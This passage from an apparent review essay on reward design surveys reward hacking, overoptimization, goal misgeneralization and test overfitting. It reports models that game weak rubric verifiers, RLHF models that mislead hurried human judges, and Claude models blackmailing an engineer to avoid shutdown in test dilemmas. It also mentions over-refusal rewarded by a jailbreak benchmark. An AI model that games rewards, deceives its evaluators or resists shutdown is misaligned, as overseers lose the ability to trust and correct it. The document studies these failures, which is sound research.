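| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
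| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.07 means two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs. Knowing which of two rewards worked better at a discount of 0.99 therefore barely helped predict which would work better at 0.8.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Ten runs are too few to rank a reward precisely among thousands, and the 107 rewards had all passed a test of correctness on easy layouts, so many of them may have differed little. Ranking the same rewards twice with the same learner would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. But the largest differences remained after many more runs. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount of 0.8 were free of hunger on about 24% of their training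 steps, compared with about 3% for agents with a discount of 0.99. Another reward had averaged 232,055 points with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. In 30 further runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, though smaller, as one would expect for a pair chosen because its gap was extreme.

The best reward also differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, where the best reward for both was the task score itself.

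### Practitioners who tuned a reward to one learner

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The participants tried four different rewards on average. Almost all (97%) departed from the task score, although every available algorithm could learn from it.

To test for overfitting, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on each person's rewards. They counted a final choice as overfit if a reward that the same person had discarded beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one of the three. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least on easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. The count includes mild cases, because the threshold is only 2% of the possible score and losing with one algorithm was enough, but other cases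 were severe. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 points with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

The final rewards were also flawed in 53% of cases regardless of the learner, because even the best policy for them failed at the task in at least one layout. One reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay at the water and collect 0.5 a step. Most participants had rated each state by how good it seemed on its own, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards.

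Knox and colleagues had suspected that tuning a reward with one algorithm biases later comparisons in that algorithm's favor, and this study makes the suspicion credible. The same bias also affects experiments in which researchers remove a component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop only because the reward doesn't suit the altered algorithm.

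### A proxy that leads early and loses later

Even with the learner fixed, the better of two rewards can depend on when training stops. Suppose a language model answers a question badly, passably or excellently, with starting probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the designer values these answers at 0, 0.5 and 1. A faithful reward uses those values. A proxy swaps the top two, giving 1 for a passable answer and 0.5 for an excellent one. In each round, the learner multiplies the probability of each answer by e to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. The plot shows how much the designer values the model's answers on average, to the nearest tenth, with the faithful reward (F) and with the proxy (P). Both start at the asterisk.

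```
value
0.9 |                                     F
0.8 |                               F
0.7 |
0.6 |                         F
0.5 |                   P     P     P     P
0.4 |             P     F
0.3 |
0.2 |       P     F
0.1 | *     F
0.0 |
    +------------------------------------------
      0     2     4     6     8     10    12   rounds
```

The proxy leads at first because its rewards for bad and passable answers are further apart, and almost all the early improvement comes from replacing bad answers with passable ones. After six rounds the values are 0.49 with the proxy and 0.42 with the faithful reward. After seven they are 0.50 and 0.52, and after 12 they are 0.50 and 0.90. A designer who compared the two rewards after six rounds would choose the proxy, which is the better choice for that budget.

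Here the proxy's policy merely stops improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports one that got worse. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubrics like those in Plesner and colleagues' study. One copy learned from the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, which matched those of a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria. Another learned from the judgments of GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the panel's on 92.1%. All other settings were the same.

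On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the copy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The copy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. A team with a budget of 200 steps would have seen no sign of the later decline in its test scores.

To find out what the models were learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

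| Verifier used in training | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. That figure came from the untrained model's ordinary answers, whereas training reinforces whatever earns credit, deserved or not. The verifier's mistake was often to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistakes about one seventh as often.

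A stronger verifier didn't make the rubric complete. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger verifier, but judges who rated answers without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

GPT-4o-mini's own scores rose until about the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop early. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce the same answers without it. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

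Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers that a verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt).

If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, accepted correct answers fall from 54% to 49% of all answers. The condition can fail early in training and hold later, partly because training reinforces wrong answers more strongly as they become more common.

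Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, including the model's own probabilities, cannot in general show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. Mahmoud and colleagues' signal can therefore be useful, but it is not guaranteed to hold, and a designer who wants to know when to stop needs some outside check of correctness.

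### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the strength of optimization by changing how long the agent trained, the size of its network, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

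In one traffic task, an agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short average commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. If ten cars all slow to 25 meters per second for a merge, their average speed is 25. If nine keep going at 30 and the tenth stands still, the average is 27, so stopping earns more proxy reward even though the tenth car never finishes its commute.

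In most cases the proxy correlated positively with the true reward across an agent's runs, even for trained agents that exploited the difference between the two. This correlation describes one policy's behavior and need not hold for another's.

Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often rewards go wrong in general. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so agents that did worse on the true reward kept patients healthier at greater expense. In one version of Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting worked better with larger networks, because skillful flying also raised the game's score.

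Later work on language models confirms that optimizing a flawed reward can widen the gap between the reward and the objective, but the evidence on model size is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold in its test environment, where a model with seven billion parameters hacked the reward at a rate of 0.48 and one with 14 billion at a rate of 0.65. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training on the visible reward widened its gap with a hidden safety score at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the models already knew a rewarding strategy and settled on it before finding a safer one. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-verifier run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and saw nearly the same rise in undeserved credit as with seven billion.

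In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, random behavior is harmless, the right amount of capability produces valuable results, and full capability ends in catastrophe, all with the same reward. The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill nearly always turns out far worse than doing nothing in particular.

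### Formulas for overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reward models fail when language models are optimized against them. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. Then they optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

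They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. With d for the square root of this divergence, the change in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly errors slow and then reverse that rise. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

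If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. With 24 million, d is 4 and the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty on divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

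*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when there is no separate reward model to inspect and fix.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their idealized model, where the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve, the average gain is at most

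σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true rewards. The smaller of K and the logarithm limits the gain, so allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3. With a million comparisons it is 9.9, which raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. To double the useful divergence, a designer has to roughly square the number of comparisons.

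Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

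### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

These experiments leave open whether a careful designer could write a simplified reward that no learner could exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, and they ask which proxies avoid this.

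Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the designer values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but never reverses a strict preference.

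The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 1 to the designer and 0 by the proxy. Another cleans the whole house with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing, which on average is worth 0.3 to the designer and 0.2 by the proxy. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

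The same construction works in general. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions gives every value in between, under both rewards. For any third policy, one mixture matches its true value and one matches its proxy value. If these two mixtures differ, the two rewards rank the third policy and a mixture halfway between them in opposite orders, which is a reversal. A proxy therefore avoids every reversal only if the two mixtures match for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically. This proof covers policies that can choose at the start which behavior to follow. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state. Over all such policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks them as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

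If the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies that includes some that behave differently, then any true reward has a safe proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still allow small mixtures of policies.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a learner won't necessarily hack a reward that is "hackable". Their definition treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster, and it includes policies that no training run would reach. A training run passes through a finite series of policies, and the designer needs the proxy to order those correctly. Those policies depend on the learner, where it starts and how long it trains.

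### Two responses to the instability

Supporters of the fidelity standard argue that these results favor a standard that doesn't depend on the learner. If changing the discount can reorder 5,196 rewards, the ranking mostly reflects the discount. A good result with a weak agent is also poor evidence about a strong one, as in the example of the cars on the ramp. A designer could have found the flaw in that reward before training by asking whether average speed is what commuters want.

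It is hard to compare a reward function with the designer's objective without considering the learner at all. EPIC's coverage distribution can suit one learner but omit the transitions another will make. STARC's guarantee avoids this problem by covering all policies, but a given learner will never reach many of them. A designer who demands a perfect score has to reject almost every proxy, including some that would have trained a good policy within the available budget.

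On the results standard, whether a reward is adequate depends on the learner and the training budget, so researchers should report all three together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly attributes reward hacking to how much the reward leaves out, how hard training optimizes it, and how the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. For the weaker medical verifier, researchers would report that using it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO improved the model until step 200 and then began to harm it. Current reporting often falls far short of this. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount, time step and rules for ending an episode.

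A verdict on a reward function based on one learner and one training budget is little use to anyone with a different learner. Booth and colleagues' definition of overfitting suggests judging a reward by its average result over a range of algorithms, settings and environments. Someone still has to choose that range, and it can't include learners that nobody has built yet.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to be tuned with the learner's other settings. Designers score the trained policies with the first, which stays fixed when the algorithm changes, and can adjust the second whenever the learner changes. This would give both sides most of what they ask for, but only where somebody can write down the first reward. In Hungry Thirsty, that reward counted the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry.

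## Who judges the trained behavior, and whether the judgment holds in new situations

Booth and colleagues would score trained policies with a reward that stays fixed, which works only if that reward is right. The strongest objection to the results standard is that a flawed task score will select the wrong policies. A designer could judge the score by the policies it selects, but would then need a second score to rate those policies. The regress ends only when somebody compares a score directly with what the designer wants, which is the comparison people make for rewards under the fidelity standard.

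The optimal reward problem assumes that the agent is limited. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that the designer is limited and will make mistakes when writing a reward. The paper equates the score in the optimal reward problem with the designer's true utility, but a designer can make the same mistakes when writing a score. For example, a designer who thinks commuters want a high average speed would also judge the traffic agents of Pan and colleagues by average speed, and would give the highest score to the agents that stopped their cars on the ramp.

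### Whether finished behavior is easier to judge

One reply is that the score doesn't have to be a formula, because people can recognize good behavior that they couldn't have specified. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) notes that a supervisor may recognize the right behavior in a complex situation without being able to demonstrate it. Few people could write a formula for natural walking, but the BIRD raters could see that the flailing humanoids weren't walking naturally.

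How well this reply works depends on the task. People agree on which pictures contain a bus, even though it is hard to say exactly what makes something look like one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on other tasks, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of an AI system. They compare this to how 19th-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence. Later experiments corrected the physicists, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that correction may come too late if the mistake is to deploy a dangerous system.

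Judges can also do badly on tasks that have a definite answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models went through RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the reading experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

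In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result. They found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The bugs were in the RLHF training, so they don't undermine the study's findings about the judges before that training. Before RLHF, the participants misjudged about 31% of the programs and 42% of the reading answers, where they would have misjudged 50% by guessing. A designer who relied on hurried judges like these would have an unreliable score even if no model had learned to exploit it.

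More time doesn't help a judge tell a harmful run from a harmless one if the two look the same in the evidence. The BIRD raters often couldn't tell from the video whether a robot's tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard it was pressing. A force sensor would have shown both, but the designer would have had to think of measuring force.

Choosing the best-looking policy makes hidden harm more likely. Suppose a search produces 100 cleaning policies. Eighty clean properly, ten knock over furniture, and ten push the dirt under the carpet, which is quicker than cleaning. A judge watching videos rejects the ten clumsy policies and approves the rest, so 90 of its 100 verdicts are correct. But if the judge then picks the fastest approved policy, it will pick one that hides the dirt. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that if AI research agents are trained for human approval, their remaining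 errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Two rewards that differ only on lava

Even a perfect judge can rate only the behavior that occurs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than grass. Its designer tests it in places without lava and doesn't think to include lava in the reward function.

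Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell it crosses. It can take a path of six dirt cells or a shortcut across three grass cells. One reward function gives lava a value of 0 because the designer forgot it, and another gives it −100, as the designer would have wanted.

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: six dirt cells | 4 | 4 |
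| Training: three grass cells | 1 | 1 |
| After deployment: six dirt cells | 4 | 4 |
| After deployment: three lava cells | 10 | −290 |

Under both rewards, the robot takes the dirt path in training, so watching it there cannot show which reward is better. After deployment, the robot crosses the lava under the first reward, as it would under any reward with a penalty of less than 2 per lava cell.

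Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the objective. It assumes that the designer tends to choose rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. In symbols,

P(r̃ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[r*(h)]),

where r̃ is the written reward, r* is the true objective and M is the training environment. h is the robot's path when it follows r̃ in M, and r*(h) is how much the designer values that path. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible objective.

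In the example, let β be 1, and suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that leads to the dirt path and one that leads to the grass. The designer wrote the first. If the true objective charges 3 for grass, the probability of that choice is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or 0.95, whatever lava is worth. If grass really costs only 1, the shortcut is worth 7 and the probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁷), or 0.05. Starting with equal belief in three objectives, the robot ends up with these probabilities:

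- 48.8% that grass costs 3 and lava is worth 0
- 48.8% that grass costs 3 and lava is worth −100
- 2.4% that grass costs 1 and lava is worth 0

The robot has learned that the designer dislikes grass and that it knows nothing about lava.

The robot must also act on this uncertainty, and planning for the average objective isn't always enough. If lava were equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, its average value would be 0 and the robot would drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the dirt path.

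"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could identify lava, but the written reward had no meaningful value for it. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training but not about lava, which looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, robots using the method ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

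In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. When the reward came from a regression on those numbers, the method again largely kept the robot out of lava. When a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate objectives that includes one close to the true objective, and it assumes that the designer's errors are random rather than biased. It uses both standards. It tries to recover the designer's objective, but its only evidence is the behavior that the written reward produces in the situations the designer had in mind.

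Ratner and colleagues used this idea to make reward design easier. People wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the method combined these rewards to infer the objective. In studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new ones. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid study, participants saw the correct path and adjusted the reward to reproduce it, so the study didn't test whether they could recognize good behavior by themselves.

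### A correct reward and an agent that ignores the coin

Trained behavior can also fail to transfer when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

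The agents became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A crude score could easily make this failure look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come only from getting killed or stuck less often.

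Langosco and colleagues saw the same problem with other ambiguous goals. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for opening chests and made keys scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

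It is also hard to say exactly what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. Its learned value estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who looked only at the value estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

| | Robot and lava | CoinRun agent |
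|---|---|---|
| Behavior in training | Good | Good |
| Reward in the new situation | Wrong | Right |
| Behavior in the new situation | Bad | Bad |
| Reward collected in the new situation | High | Low |

The last row shows why a faithful reward is useful in practice, even though it didn't prevent the failure. When the agent misses the coin, its reward is low, so a designer who tests it on new levels can see the problem. The designer couldn't detect the lava robot's failure from its reward, which would be highest when it drove into the lava.

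For CoinRun, the fix was to vary the training levels and keep the same reward. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. But a little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

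### Good scores from training on the test

The training environments in the lava and coin examples left something out. A developer can cause a similar problem by training on cases like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example conversations and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotage a competing AI's work.

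| Training material | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on these tests, but the researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. The advice data was much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

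Using different material helped little by itself. Claude also rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The researchers think good training data must teach the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which resembled the tests. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

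Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Most of those experiments used example conversations instead of rewards, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

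A developer who chooses between training signals by one behavioral test could pick a signal that works only on that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately made this kind of selection in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for ways to train small language models to resist prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions for the model. When the agents' only score was a single benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, the same method closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

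The same happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. Three teams of agents each optimized for a different benchmark and improved their score on it, but each team's winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on the benchmarks that team hadn't seen. Optimizing for one benchmark could also reward a model for refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for making the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%.

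### Tests that would support a judgment by results

Using several tests helps. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, so an agent that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero. For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the top method also improved on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

That benchmark is no longer an independent test once somebody uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used it to pick among the leading methods, so they evaluated the chosen method with a further audit not used in the selection. A designer could similarly train policies in one set of environments, choose between rewards in a second, and report results only from a third. The third set should differ in ways that matter, as the CoinRun levels did when the coin moved, since more levels with the coin at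 the right end would not have revealed the problem.

The final evaluator should also have different weaknesses from the one used for selection. If five judges each miss a fault 10% of the time, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI judges with common training data are likely to share errors, and that people may overestimate how much several agreeing results prove. Even a fresh audit needs its own validation. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit used by Chen and colleagues is only a proxy for real-world misbehavior.

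Designers can also look for situations where candidate rewards disagree, rather than wait for them to come up. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extends inverse reward design in this way. Its program keeps a set of possible objectives and searches for the environment where the designer's next reward would most reduce the uncertainty about which is right. In the lava example, two objectives are equally likely and differ only on lava, so a map with lava on the shortcut could distinguish them, unlike another map of dirt and grass.

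He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to change lanes in traffic. Fourteen robotics experts wrote rewards, saw how the car would drive in a new environment, and revised them. Rewards revised in environments chosen by the program led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards revised in environments chosen at random or because they looked difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In several cases that the experts rated as bad driving, the car broke none of the seven rules used to count violations, for example because it narrowly avoided a crash. Those rules would also miss tailgating.

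Comparing rewards would not have exposed the CoinRun failure, because the reward was correct. To expose it, the designer would have to compare goals the agent might have learned, such as getting the coin and going right, and look for levels where they lead to different behavior. Both kinds of search are limited to environments the simulator can produce, so they can't find lava if nobody has put it in the simulator. He and Dragan say their method works best when these environments include everything the robot will meet after deployment.
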